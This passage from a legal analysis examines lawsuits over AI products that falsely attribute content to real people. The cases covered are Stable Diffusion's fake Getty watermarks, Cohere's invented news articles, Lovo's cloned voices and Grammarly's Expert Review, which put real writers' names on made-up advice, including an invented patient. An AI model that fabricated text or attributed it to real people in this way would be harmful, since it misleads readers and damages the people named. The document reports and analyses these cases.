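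Some later cases support her reading. Section 43(a) also prohibits false advertising, and some plaintiffs have tried to avoid Dastar by calling a false author credit a false advertisement. Several courts have rejected this argument. One of the cases Geddes cites is Antidote v. Bloomsbury (2006), which arose from a novel by "JT LeRoy", a writer who turned out not to exist. The court thought Dastar would mean nothing if plaintiffs could relabel a complaint about authorship as one about advertising.

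A newspaper company produces its articles much as Dastar produced its videos, so a fake Guardian article misstates its origin even under the Supreme Court's narrow definition of "origin". A novelist does not make the books and has to rely on false endorsement instead. The Court was interpreting only the word "origin", and its worry that sellers who name a creator could be sued for implying the creator's approval assumes that falsely implying approval is still unlawful.

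For that reason, Geddes overstates the gap when she writes that creators have no remedy, and she accepts in a footnote that false endorsement claims may survive. Creators can also draw on King v. Innovation Books (1992), in which the federal appeals court in New York barred the makers of a film from calling it "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man" because most of it had nothing to do with his story. The decision predates Dastar, but it concerned a false credit to King, a situation McMahon says Dastar does not affect.

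The amendment might not cover the fake Friedman books that prompted it. The wording Geddes quotes, by the law professor Justin Hughes, applies only to works protected by copyright, and US law gives no copyright to text that a machine wrote without a human author. If the fake books were written that way, they would fall outside the new definition. The wording would help a writer much more if someone else sold the writer's own copyrighted book under a different name.

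### Getty: false watermarks at a full trial

*Getty Images v Stability AI* (Smith 2025) was decided on evidence from witnesses and experts whom both sides had cross-examined, which the New York judge did not have. Getty licenses photographs and illustrations, and it protects previews on its websites with a watermark, a grey banner bearing the name Getty Images or iStock, its sister service. Stability AI, a London company, trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures that included many of these previews. The model learned to associate certain kinds of picture with a banner and sometimes drew one on the pictures it generated.

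During the trial Getty dropped its main copyright claims, partly because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It kept a narrower copyright claim about importing the model, along with its claims for trade mark infringement and passing off.

Getty first had to prove, for each version of the model, that at least one real user in Britain had probably generated a false watermark. Stability made this easier for the early versions by conceding that watermarks appeared to a "non-trivial" extent. Smith also relied on users' Reddit posts and emailed complaints. She discounted most of Getty's own experiments because the prompts were contrived, but gave weight to those using the phrases "vector art" and "news photo", which real users were known to type.

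| Version of Stable Diffusion | Did a British user probably generate a false watermark? | Infringement found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4, used through Stability's own online services | Yes, both Getty Images and iStock | Yes, for iStock |
| 2.0 and 2.1, downloaded or used online | Yes, Getty Images only | Yes, for Getty Images, on an example from version 2.1 |
| XL and 1.6 | No evidence | None |

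Stability was not responsible for copies of the first versions that people downloaded from pages run by CompVis, a university research group. Getty had searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord for watermarked images made with XL and 1.6 and found none, although by one estimate users had made more than 12 billion images with the various versions by August 2023. Smith inferred that Stability had filtered watermarked pictures out of the training data well enough to solve the problem.

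Getty might have had a stronger case if it had used Stability's own records. Stability held about 243 million images that users had made on DreamStudio, its public website. Stability's solicitors said that transferring the images would take 472 hours and that storing them would be very expensive, and Getty did not press for them. The judge said that Getty could at least have examined a sample and, having decided against it to save money, could not complain about the result. The publishers suing Cohere are likely to need the same kind of record, because prompts typed by investigators may be enough to survive a motion to dismiss but not to persuade a court at trial.

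Stability's main defence was that its users make the pictures. It relied on European decisions that protect intermediaries. In Google France (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that Google did not itself use trade marks by letting advertisers choose their rivals' marks as keywords for advertisements. Later decisions described use as active behaviour with direct or indirect control.

Stability's barrister told the court that the user was completely in control of the model, but accepted under questioning from the judge that this was an overstatement. Professor Hany Farid, an expert witness, contrasted the model with Photoshop, where the artist places every pixel. He said that someone who writes a detailed prompt has some control over the picture but loses it on pressing the button. The judge agreed. Stability had done much more than supply a tool, since it had chosen the training data for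 the later versions and run the online services for the earlier ones.

Stability had argued that nobody wants a watermark, since it spoils the picture. This helped Getty, because a user who does not want a watermark can hardly be the one controlling when it appears. Stability's terms made users "solely responsible" for their images, but that did not change the judge's view.

This reasoning applies to Command, with one complication. Smith thought that people might feel responsible for an output they had deliberately sought, and the trial did not cover images whose prompts included the words "Getty Images". Every user in the Cohere examples had asked for a particular publisher's article. But someone who asks for a Guardian article wants the real one, and doesn't want a fake any more than an image user wants a watermark. Smith's point fits better when someone asks Command to make up a Guardian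 article, because that person is seeking a fake.

Smith had no witness who had been misled, but held that she did not need one to find confusion. She found that some people using DreamStudio would think Getty had supplied the picture, despite Stability's name and logo on the page. Developers who downloaded the model would know better, but many would still think Getty had licensed its photographs to train it. An October 2022 message in Getty's customer records was from someone who evidently thought so. The New York judge drew a similar inference from the publishers' licensing deals. If that inference is right, each new deal between a publisher and an AI company makes false attributions elsewhere more believable.

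Getty won very little, and Smith called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". The findings of infringement rest on particular pictures, including one of spaceships and one of a Japanese temple garden, because the model generates each watermark anew and many are too garbled to mislead anyone. Smith could not determine how many clear watermarks British users had generated. She rejected Getty's claim that the watermarks had damaged its reputation and refused additional damages.

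### Why the judge left passing off undecided

Getty treated its passing off claim as one that would succeed if its trade mark claim did. Stability objected that passing off may not cover confusion that arises only after the customer has bought the product. The High Court had noted this point in Thom Browne v Adidas (2024) without settling it. By the time a watermark appeared, the user had already downloaded the model or signed up for the service, so the false mark could not have influenced that decision.

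Smith doubted that Getty's simple approach was right on these facts. But Getty had not argued the point properly, and a win would have added nothing to its trade mark findings. She invited further submissions when she sent the parties her draft judgment, but neither side made any, so she made no ruling.

The unresolved point could defeat many English claims over chatbots. The gardener in the earlier example had opened the chatbot before it invented the scientist's words, just as the DreamStudio user had signed up before the watermark appeared. A claimant could reply that people choose these products repeatedly. DreamStudio users, for example, bought credits and spent them on each batch of pictures, so a watermark on one batch might encourage them to buy another. That argument would be stronger for a service that charges by use than for a free chatbot.

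Trade mark law avoids the problem because confusion after the sale can count. But it helps only people and companies with a registered mark, and few individuals have one.

According to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI Focus on Trade Mark Infringement*, on 16 December 2025 the trial judge, Smith, gave Getty permission to appeal on the importation point and refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. That refusal does not prevent Stability from asking the Court of Appeal directly. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was to take its copyright argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026. That argument does not include passing off, so the appeal is unlikely to settle whether passing off covers a false mark that the customer sees only after signing up.

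### Cohere since the ruling, and the Britannica suits

The Cohere case is now in discovery. On 18 June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their policies on newsroom AI use (Weld, 2026, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*). Neither side has yet had to prove its case on the invented articles.

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster have brought similar claims in the same court, against Perplexity in September 2025 and OpenAI in March 2026. They allege that both companies' products invent text and attribute it to the publishers. They also allege that Perplexity reproduces passages with parts missing and shows them beside Britannica's name. The reasoning in Cohere concerned a model with retrieval off, so the Perplexity suit tests whether it also covers a product that answers from search results.

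The harder issue in these suits may be how much falsely attributed text a trademark claim requires. Command allegedly supplied complete articles, which a reader could mistake for the publisher's product. A chatbot that writes "according to Britannica" before a false sentence misstates what Britannica said, but the answer plainly comes from the chatbot. Nominative fair use is a better defence there, because the chatbot uses the name to refer to Britannica, though wrongly. The publishers would reply that the name makes the whole answer seem reliable and so helps to sell the service. If courts accepted that argument, trademark claims would cover a great many ordinary misquotations, and judges may hesitate to go that far.

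### A reporter whose byline the model invents

If a fake newspaper article also carries a real reporter's byline, her newspaper can sue as the publishers did. The reporter has a harder case, because section 43(a) generally protects a personal name only if the public associates it with particular goods or services.

When courts apply the Polaroid factors to a person, they usually measure the strength of the mark by how well the defendant's customers know her. In Electra v. 59 Murray Enterprises (2021), professional models sued New York strip clubs that had used their photographs in advertising. The federal appeals court rejected their false endorsement claims because they had not shown they were recognisable enough for customers to be confused. A city hall reporter may have tens of thousands of readers who have never noticed her name. Jane Friedman is much closer to the publishers' position,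 as is a columnist or a writer who sells a newsletter under her own name.

A court that follows Geddes's reading of Dastar would say that the false byline does not misstate the article's origin, because the byline names the writer and the newspaper produces the article. The reporter would do better to argue that readers will think she works with Cohere or has approved its product. Cohere would reply that nobody takes a byline as a recommendation of the software that displays it. She could answer that a well-known reporter's name makes the software look better informed than it is. But that argument works only if readers know her name, so she would need the evidence of recognition that the models in Electra lacked.

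The Getty pictures show the same imbalance on a small scale. A genuine Getty watermark includes the photographer's name under the company's. In the false watermarks, the company's name was sometimes clear enough to infringe, but the photographer's was an illegible smudge, probably because the model had seen the company's name on far more pictures than any one photographer's. Stability argued that the smudge should have warned people, but Smith disagreed because busy customers would not look at it. The photographers had no name in the picture to sue over. A reporter at least has a legible name, since a language model can spell any byline correctly.

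She would have a better claim in England, because section 84 does not depend on how well known she is. But like the soil scientist, she would have difficulty with the words "public" and "reason to believe".

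## Cloned voices of working actors: Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two New York voice-over actors whose recordings appear in advertisements, games and television programmes, sued Lovo in May 2024. Lovo sells subscriptions to an AI voice generator called Genny. The actors allege that the company made their voices speak words they never recorded and sold the voices under invented names, so unlike a reporter given a false byline, they were not named. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Oetken (2025) ruled only on Lovo's motion to dismiss, and the allegations have not been proved since.

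### From Fiverr to "Kyle Snow"

In October 2019 a stranger on Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace, asked Sage to record some scripts. When she asked what they were for, he said they were test scripts for radio advertisements and for internal use only. He paid her $400. The actors allege that he was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders. In May 2020 a Lovo employee using an anonymous account paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings after guaranteeing, at Lehrman's request, that the buyer would use them only for its research project.

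In July 2023 the two actors listened to an episode of Deadline's Strike Talk, a podcast about the Hollywood strikes, and heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating part of it. The producers had used a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling the voice as "Kyle Snow", apparently as the default voice in its software. Sage then found that Lovo was offering her voice as "Sally Coleman". In a 2020 pitch to investors, later posted on YouTube, Lovo had played a clip of her real recording alongside the clone.

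Lovo told the actors' lawyer that it had permission, that the two voices had sold badly, and that it had taken them down. The actors say the voices stayed available. According to Law360's *Lehrman et al v. Lovo, Inc*, Lovo also argued in 2024 that the actors had not plausibly shown that the voices were theirs.

Lovo never told anyone that Lehrman had narrated the podcast. Friends and colleagues told him the voice was virtually identical to his, and anyone who knew him could have assumed he had taken the job. A listener who had never heard of him would not have formed a false belief about him, and this difference between listeners mattered to the federal claims.

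### The ruling, claim by claim

| Claim | Result in July 2025 | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages plausibly limited how Lovo could use the recordings, and its agents' screen names were enough to bind it |
| False association (Lanham Act) | Dismissed | The voices were what the actors sold, not a mark showing who was selling |
| False advertising (Lanham Act) | Dismissed | Lovo openly advertised the voices as clones, and a false claim to hold the rights does not concern a product's nature or quality |
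| Copyright: Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo played part of it to promote its product |
| Copyright: training Genny | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright: the cloned speech | Dismissed | Copyright in a sound recording does not cover a new recording that imitates it |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survived | "Voice" includes a digital clone of a voice |
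| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers rights that it plausibly did not have |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and identified no loss of the kind New York compensates |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces them |

The consumer protection claim concerned Lovo's promise to give paying subscribers full commercial rights to the cloned voices. Oetken held that subscribers could themselves be liable under the Civil Rights Law, so they had plausibly received less than they paid for. The actors could sue over that promise as Lovo's competitors. They alleged that Lovo could take their customers only because it presented the clones as legally safe.

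### Midler, Waits and the need for a famous voice

Advertisers used to hire people to imitate voices, as Genny now does. Ford wanted a Bette Midler song for a commercial, and when she turned it down, the company hired another singer and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible (Vondran, 2026, *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*). In Midler v. Ford (1988), the federal appeals court for the western states held that California's common law gives a professional singer a claim if her voice is distinctive and "widely known" and someone deliberately imitates it to sell a product. Midler's claim under California's publicity statute failed because the voice in the commercial belonged to the impersonator.

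In Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992), the makers of a Doritos commercial chose a singer because he could imitate Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do advertisements. The Ninth Circuit upheld awards of more than $2 million. TMCA's *who owns an ai celebrity* notes that the court also accepted that such an imitation can be a false endorsement under the Lanham Act. On the state claim, the court approved a jury instruction that a voice is widely known if a large number of people across a fairly large area know it.

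Fame mattered to both claims. Ford paid for an imitation of Midler because listeners already had feelings about her, and an unknown singer has no such following to exploit. False endorsement also depends on listeners recognising the voice, since they can't conclude that Tom Waits endorses Doritos unless they think he is the singer.

Federal courts in New York do not require plaintiffs to be celebrities. In Bondar v. LASplash Cosmetics (2012), a case about a model's photographs, the court said that less recognition could be enough, but that a completely anonymous face could not support a claim. Recognition is easy to allege but hard to prove. The models in Electra lost because they lacked evidence of it, and another group of models lost a similar appeal in Souza v. Exotic Island Enterprises (2023).

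### Why the federal claim failed

Lovo argued that the Lanham Act can never protect a voice alone. Oetken disagreed, since courts already protected a celebrity's image and persona and he saw no reason to leave out voices. He cited Facenda v. N.F.L. Films (2008), which concerned altered recordings of a famous sportscaster in a documentary about a football video game. Lovo also objected that Lehrman and Sage were not celebrities, but they had alleged that they were well known in their trade, which was enough at that stage.

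The claim also failed on a point Lovo had barely developed. A mark tells buyers where a product comes from. Lehrman's clients buy his voice for its tone and delivery and use it as content, not to tell the audience who made the advertisement. Oetken compared this with Pirone v. MacMillan (1990), in which Babe Ruth's daughters sued over a baseball calendar containing photographs of him. Ruth was recognisable, but the pictures showed what was in the calendar and did not suggest who had published or approved it.

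He also worried about the consequences of the actors' theory. Liability under the Lanham Act does not require intent to copy, so a newcomer who happened to sound like Sage could be sued for using her natural voice. Owners can also transfer trademark rights. The Cousteau Society, to which the explorer Jacques Cousteau had assigned his rights, had successfully sued his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her business.

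The Midler rule protects innocent sound-alikes by requiring deliberate imitation. A judge applying the Lanham Act cannot easily add that requirement, so Oetken instead limited liability through the definition of a mark. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), law professor Rebecca Tushnet welcomes such a limit, but she wants courts to admit that whether something is used as a mark is not purely a question of fact about consumers. She also suggests that celebrity advertisements are different because the service a star sells there is endorsement, so using the star's identity looks like using a mark.

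Oetken said expressly that Lehrman and Sage did not lose because too few people knew them. The ruling still leaves working performers worse off than stars. Listeners who hear Midler's voice in a car advertisement may think that she recommends the car, but when Kyle Snow describes a car, they hear a narrator, which is what the client wanted. A voice actor could get past Oetken's objection by showing that the public treats the voice as a brand, using evidence such as consumer studies, press coverage and advertising budgets. Few actors whose names never appear on their work will have such evidence, and those who do will be fairly famous.

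### Sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law

New York's statute began with an unknown person. In Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box (1902), a flour company had put a young woman's portrait on its advertising posters without asking her, and the state's highest court held that she had no claim. The legislature responded the next year. Section 50 now forbids using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and section 51 lets that person sue. A plaintiff must prove four things:

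- the defendant used the plaintiff's name, picture, likeness or voice;
- it did so within New York;
- it did so for advertising or trade;
- it had no written consent.

Nothing in the list requires the plaintiff to be famous or a customer to be confused. The plaintiff must be recognisable, but only in the sense that someone could identify her from what the defendant used. In Cohen v. Herbal Concepts (1984), a woman and her small daughter could take their case to a jury over an advertisement that showed them only from behind, because the woman's husband had recognised them. To show that they were recognisable, Lehrman and Sage had statements from people in their industry and Lovo's boast that its clones were "practically indistinguishable" from real voices.

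Lovo's best argument came from section 50-f, a 2021 amendment that expressly protects dead people against digital replicas. Lovo reasoned that if the legislature had to mention replicas to protect the dead, the older sections must not cover replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held in Lohan v. Take-Two (2018) that a computer-generated image can count as a person's "portrait", so the legislature had no need to say so again. He saw even less reason to read "voice" narrowly, because the word does not refer to any particular medium.

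The invented names did not help Lovo either. New York courts have often rejected claims over fictional characters that merely resemble someone, but the judge distinguished those cases because Lovo had allegedly taken the whole voice. Otherwise, he wrote, any company could avoid the statute by giving a stolen voice a new name. Under his reading, a newcomer who sounds like Sage would not be liable, because she is using her own voice.

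The one-year time limit was a more serious obstacle because Lovo had published much of the material well before May 2023. But a new publication restarts the limit, and Genny could keep producing new speech in the same voices for as long as Lovo offered them. Oetken thought this exception plausibly applied and left the factual questions for later. If other courts agree, developers of generative products will find it harder to argue that the time limit runs from a product's first release.

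Like other right-of-publicity laws, the statute does not cover news or commentary, so the podcast that alerted Lehrman, which discussed a labour dispute, may be lawful. Tushnet doubts that selling the clone, as opposed to advertising with it, counts as a use in "trade" under New York law. Oetken relied mainly on Lovo's tutorials, promotional articles and investor pitch, and added almost in passing that Lehrman's voice was the default product. If Tushnet is right, the actors could recover for the marketing but not for the many projects that subscribers made with their voices. She also expects Lovo to argue that a seller may incidentally use a person's identity to advertise a lawful product.

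The wrong under the statute is using the voice without written consent, so the statute does not compensate anyone for the falsehood itself either. This helps plaintiffs whom few people would recognise. The journalist Julia Angwin relies on the same two sections in her suit against Superhuman.

### Bankruptcy and the voice cases of 2026

The actors amended their complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo moved to dismiss the revised claim that training Genny had infringed their copyright, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *lerhman v lovo*. On 27 May 2026, three weeks before the hearing on that motion, Lovo filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) invoked the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company, and the judge stayed the case the next day without hearing the motion.

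Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure can hardly include much for the actors' claims. The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* adds that the case is listed as "no-asset," meaning creditors should expect little or nothing. The bankruptcy stay protects Lovo but not its subscribers, though the one-year limit for suing subscribers has probably run out for most of what they made.

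The next test is Greene v. Google. David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, says that the male host in the audio summaries of Google's NotebookLM imitates him, and that friends and former colleagues asked whether he had licensed his voice. Google says that it used a professional actor. It moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about copied recordings and that his claims were therefore copyright claims. In July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent the case back to state court (*Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026). Judge Charles Breyer reasoned that the complaint concerned what the product sounded like, and that nobody can hold copyright in a voice. Vondran reports that he treated the case as Midler with software in place of the impersonator.

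That agrees with Oetken on copyright, but it does not decide whether Google did wrong. Greene may need his fame more than Lehrman did. The common-law claim in Midler requires a widely known voice, and because Midler lost under the California statute, Google can argue that an imitation does not use Greene's "voice". In New York, Oetken read the same word to include a clone.

Copyright may be a greater threat to performers who agreed to the original recording. In Delacruz v. Roc Nation, decided five days after the Greene order, a model said that a company had put her photographs on billboards when she had allowed their use only on social media. A federal court in Los Angeles held that copyright law displaced her publicity claim, a result that *court finds ROP claim preempted* (2026) doubts. Lehrman and Sage also agreed to a recording for limited purposes. The reasoning in Delacruz fits Lovo's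 use of Sage's actual clip better than it fits the speech Genny generated, because reusing a photograph means reusing a copyrighted work, while Sally Coleman's sentences are new recordings. Book narrators and others are suing Google and Meta over the use of their voices to develop AI, and both companies had asked federal judges to dismiss the suits by August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

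## AI editing advice in the names of real writers: Angwin v. Superhuman

Superhuman, the San Francisco company that owns the writing assistant Grammarly, put real writers' names on advice its software had made up. The journalist Julia Angwin sued the company in New York in March 2026. Superhuman does not deny that it displayed writers' names without asking them, so the dispute is mainly about whether it needed their permission.

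### What Expert Review showed its users

Grammarly corrects people's writing as they type, and the company claims 40 million daily users. In August 2025 it added a tool called Expert Review to its $12-a-month plan. According to the complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (Romer-Friedman and Berman, 2026), the tool displayed the messages "reading your text" and "finding experts to review your piece", followed by a line such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and a short biography calling her an investigative journalist and Pulitzer Prize finalist.

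Comments, each with an expert's name on it, then appeared beside particular passages. Those under Angwin's name included "Sharpen the opening", "Lead with personal stake" and "Clarify the 'so what' after each finding". Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by the expert, and another click pasted sample text into the user's draft.

The other experts included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the journalist Kara Swisher and the former Federal Trade Commission member Julie Brill. Some, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan, were dead. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* reports that the tool also named lesser-known academics.

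*Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* describes how Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried Expert Review on a colleague's draft about a protest at OpenAI. The tool used the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, to recommend starting with sensory details such as chalk dust in the air, and cited his book *Bad Blood* as the inspiration.

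Angwin saw a worse example in screenshots from a friend. Grammarly had suggested, under her name, a new opening for a news article about hospital websites that sent patients' details to Facebook. The opening described a patient called Laura, whom the software made up. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, Angwin (2026) calls this deception. A news editor who gave such advice would be telling a reporter to fabricate. Angwin's complaint doesn't mention Laura, although the example would help her case more than most of the bland comments the complaint quotes.

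### Discovery, opt-out and shutdown

Expert Review ran for about seven months before many of the people it named heard of it. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* traces the early coverage to a Wired article of 4 March 2026. Reporters at The Verge, a technology news site, then found their own names in the tool. Newton published his account on 9 March, and Angwin learned from it that she was one of the experts the tool named.

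Superhuman told Newton that experts could opt out by email. But it had not told the experts that it was using their names, and Angwin pointed out in her newsletter that there was no public list to check. Users couldn't request a particular reviewer either, so an expert who bought a subscription to look for her own name might never see it. In *grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars*, one scholar writes that she found several colleagues in the tool but could not get it to offer her as a reviewer.

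On 11 March Superhuman withdrew the feature and apologised, saying it had "clearly missed the mark", according to beSpacific's *Grammarly says it will stop using AI to clone experts without permission*. Angwin sued the same day. Her newsletter dates both events to Thursday 12 March, but the court's stamp on the complaint and SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly shuts down 'Expert Review' after pushback from the real experts* (2026) are both dated Wednesday 11 March. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, says the company announced the shutdown well before the lawsuit. Which came first makes little legal difference, because withdrawing the feature does not excuse seven months of past use, though the withdrawal leaves less for an injunction to forbid.

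By the next morning, her lawyer had heard from 40 to 50 other people who objected to appearing in the tool, according to a Nieman Lab report quoted by Caetano.

The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl in the Southern District of New York, the same court that decided Lovo and Cohere. It has no reported motion, ruling or settlement as of early December 2026, and Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists no coverage after the day of filing.

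### Angwin's claims and the proposed class

Angwin relies on California's common-law right of publicity, section 3344 of California's Civil Code, and sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's name for advertising or trade in the state without written consent. As a fallback, she claims unjust enrichment, arguing that Superhuman should not keep money it made at the experts' expense.

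Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent, with a subclass of New York residents. Her lawyers estimate that the class has at least hundreds of members. A judge has to approve a class action before it can bind anyone else, and Koeltl has not yet done so.

Part of the harm Angwin alleges is loss of control. A student who got a bad grade after following the advice might blame her, though she had nothing to do with it. The experts also went unpaid, and there is some evidence of what permission might have cost. PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* describes another AI company offering one of the named writers $2,000 for a similar use. Superhuman's online store now has a 70/30 revenue split for people who build AI assistants on its platform, including experts who want to sell their advice.

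California's common-law claim requires that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity to its own advantage, without consent, and that this caused injury. Section 3344 also requires the use to be knowing. It covers names used "on or in products, merchandise, or goods" or to advertise or sell goods or services.

That wording gives Superhuman an argument, because a Grammarly subscription looks more like a service than a product, and the statute does not mention names that merely appear inside a service. The company could also say that a subscriber saw Angwin's name only after paying, too late to influence the purchase, just as the DreamStudio user saw Getty's watermark after signing up. But Newton used Expert Review on a free trial, and someone on a free trial has not yet decided to buy. Judge McMahon accepted similar reasoning about Cohere's trial offer.

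The California claims face a more basic problem because Angwin lives in New York. A federal court there follows New York's rules for choosing between states' laws. In Rogers v. Grimaldi (1989), the federal appeals court in New York held that those rules apply the law of the plaintiff's home state to right of publicity claims. Her lawyers seem to have anticipated this, since they allege that Superhuman gathered the experts' details and built the tool in California. If Koeltl follows Rogers, she keeps her New York claim, but class members elsewhere would have to rely on their own states' laws. In a New York Times essay quoted in FlowingData's *why sue grammarly* (2026), Angwin complains that some states protect only celebrities and some cover only advertising. Those differences would make a nationwide class hard to maintain, though adding a Californian plaintiff might save part of it.

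The unjust enrichment claim looks weak too. In Lovo, Oetken dismissed the same claim because the Civil Rights Law displaces it.

### What section 3344 pays

The California statute is valuable to plaintiffs because of its remedies. A successful plaintiff recovers her actual losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use that those losses do not already reflect. To establish those profits, she has to prove only the gross revenue attributable to the use, and the company must then prove what it can deduct. Punitive damages are available, and the losing side pays the winner's legal fees, so Angwin could end up paying Superhuman's lawyers on this claim. Section 51 in New York allows an injunction, damages and, if the defendant acted knowingly, exemplary damages, but it sets no minimum award.

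The $750 minimum helps people whose names have no market price, but a plaintiff cannot collect it for each use. In Miller v. Collectors Universe (2008), a company that authenticates collectibles had put the plaintiff's name on 14,060 certificates without his consent. He asked for $750 per certificate, over $10 million in all. A California appeals court awarded him $750 in total. The same rule would apply to an expert whose name appeared on ten thousand Grammarly comments.

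Profits could come to more, but they are hard to trace to this tool. Grammarly's paid plan contains about a dozen tools, and Mehrotra says that hardly anyone used this one. Angwin's lawyers will want to show that the famous names attracted subscribers who never used the tool.

### Why not false endorsement?

Angwin's lawyers did not plead a claim under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, even though a comment with her name on it could suggest that she works with Grammarly.

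| Claim | Is likely confusion necessary? | Is a well-known plaintiff necessary? | Is knowledge necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False endorsement (Lanham Act) | Yes | In practice, yes: the defendant's customers must recognise the name | No |
| California common law | No | No, where the defendant used a name | No |
| California section 3344 | No | No | Yes |
| New York sections 50 and 51 | No | No | Only for exemplary damages |

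King could probably show that Grammarly's customers know his name, but an obscure academic on the same list could not, just as the models in Electra could not show that they were recognized. Under the Lanham Act, Superhuman could also argue that the words "inspired by" on the screen made confusion unlikely.

California law has long protected ordinary professionals. In Fairfield v. American Photocopy (1955), a manufacturer's advertisement listed a Los Angeles lawyer among the satisfied users of its copying machine, although he had sent the machine back. The court held that he had a claim and that an honest mistake was no defence.

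Publicity claims also suit a class action better than a federal claim would. A judge will approve a class seeking damages only if the questions its members share outweigh the individual ones. Recognition and confusion would vary from King to the least-known academic, but whether Superhuman used names in trade without consent is much the same question for everyone. However, publicity claims raise the choice-of-law problem, which a federal claim would have avoided.

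Section 3344's knowledge requirement may be harder for Angwin to meet than it first appears. Mehrotra told The Verge that the names came straight from commercial language models, which picked experts to suit each piece of writing. Superhuman could argue that nobody at the company knew the software would name Angwin. She would answer that the company deliberately built a tool to display real people's names and logged the results. A court would probably accept that as knowing use, but California courts have rarely had to apply the requirement to names that software chose.

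### The company's defence: credit, not impersonation

In The Verge's interview *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, Mehrotra called Expert Review a bad feature and apologised for it, but maintained that it was lawful. The interviewer was Nilay Patel, the site's editor-in-chief, whose name had also appeared in the tool.

Mehrotra argued that people who publish want others to use their ideas and credit them, and that nobody can credit a writer without using her name. He said each suggestion named and linked to a particular work, and the panel carried notices disclaiming any relationship between the experts and the company. If naming writers this way counts as a commercial use that needs consent, he said, it is hard to explain why a podcast can discuss someone without a signed release. Patel had discussed Mehrotra on his own show the week before.

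The argument also has a practical side. Grammarly's rivals draw on writers' published work too, usually without saying whose. A rule that makes companies liable only when they name their sources would encourage them to stop naming anyone. Newton, who hated the feature, partly concedes this. He thinks the larger problem is the use of his work that he can't see, and that Grammarly "just had the bad manners to put my name on it".

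The case depends a good deal on what counts as credit. Crediting a writer means telling readers that an idea is in her work, which they can check, while impersonating her means presenting new words as hers. The phrases "applying ideas from" and "inspired by" give credit, but the rest of the screen is harder to read that way. Users saw a message that the tool was finding experts "to review your piece", which implies that those experts would read it. The writers' names appeared on comments like those a colleague leaves in a shared document, with small check marks that Patel thought made them look official. The support page promised "insights from leading professionals" and disclaimed any affiliation a few hundred words further down.

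Newton and Mehrotra also describe the notices differently. Newton saw Swisher's name in blue beside the text, with no sign there that software had written the comment, while Mehrotra says there was a disclosure next to every link. Both could be right if the disclosures were in the panel and the bare names were in the document, which discovery can settle.

The feature also did a poor job of crediting writers. The source links were often broken or led to pages with no editing advice on them, according to The Verge Today's *Grammarly expert review ai saga* (2026). Patel read out a suggestion "inspired by" his podcast, The Vergecast, about adding emotional words to a headline, and said he had never given such advice in more than 15 years as an editor. Mehrotra agreed that nobody can work out how a person edits from their finished articles. That concession is damaging, because if published work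 does not reveal a writer's editing advice, a link to that work does not support the advice attributed to the writer.

Mehrotra then compared Expert Review to a person who reads someone's work and says, perhaps wrongly, what they take from it. Patel replied that everyone knows whose opinion that person is giving. Mehrotra is right that the law should leave such a commentator alone, but a commentator uses their own name, and Expert Review presented its commentary under the writer's name.

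Winning this argument would not be enough for Superhuman. Patel pointed out that Angwin's lawsuit is not about impersonation, and the statutes she relies on don't mention it. Even if every comment had been an accurate quotation from her books, using her name to sell a paid editing service could still require her consent, unless an exception applied. The distinction would matter much more in England, where section 84 protects Angwin only if the words on the screen name her as an author, so "inspired by" would be a respectable defence.

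### News, public interest and the First Amendment

The exceptions that let newspapers name people without permission come partly from the statutes and partly from the First Amendment. Section 3344 exempts news, public affairs and sports accounts, and political campaigns. New York courts reach a similar result by reading "trade" to exclude matters of public interest, which they define broadly. In Stephano v. News Group (1984), New York's highest court applied the exception to a magazine column about a bomber jacket that told readers where to buy it, and held that the publisher's profit motive did not matter.

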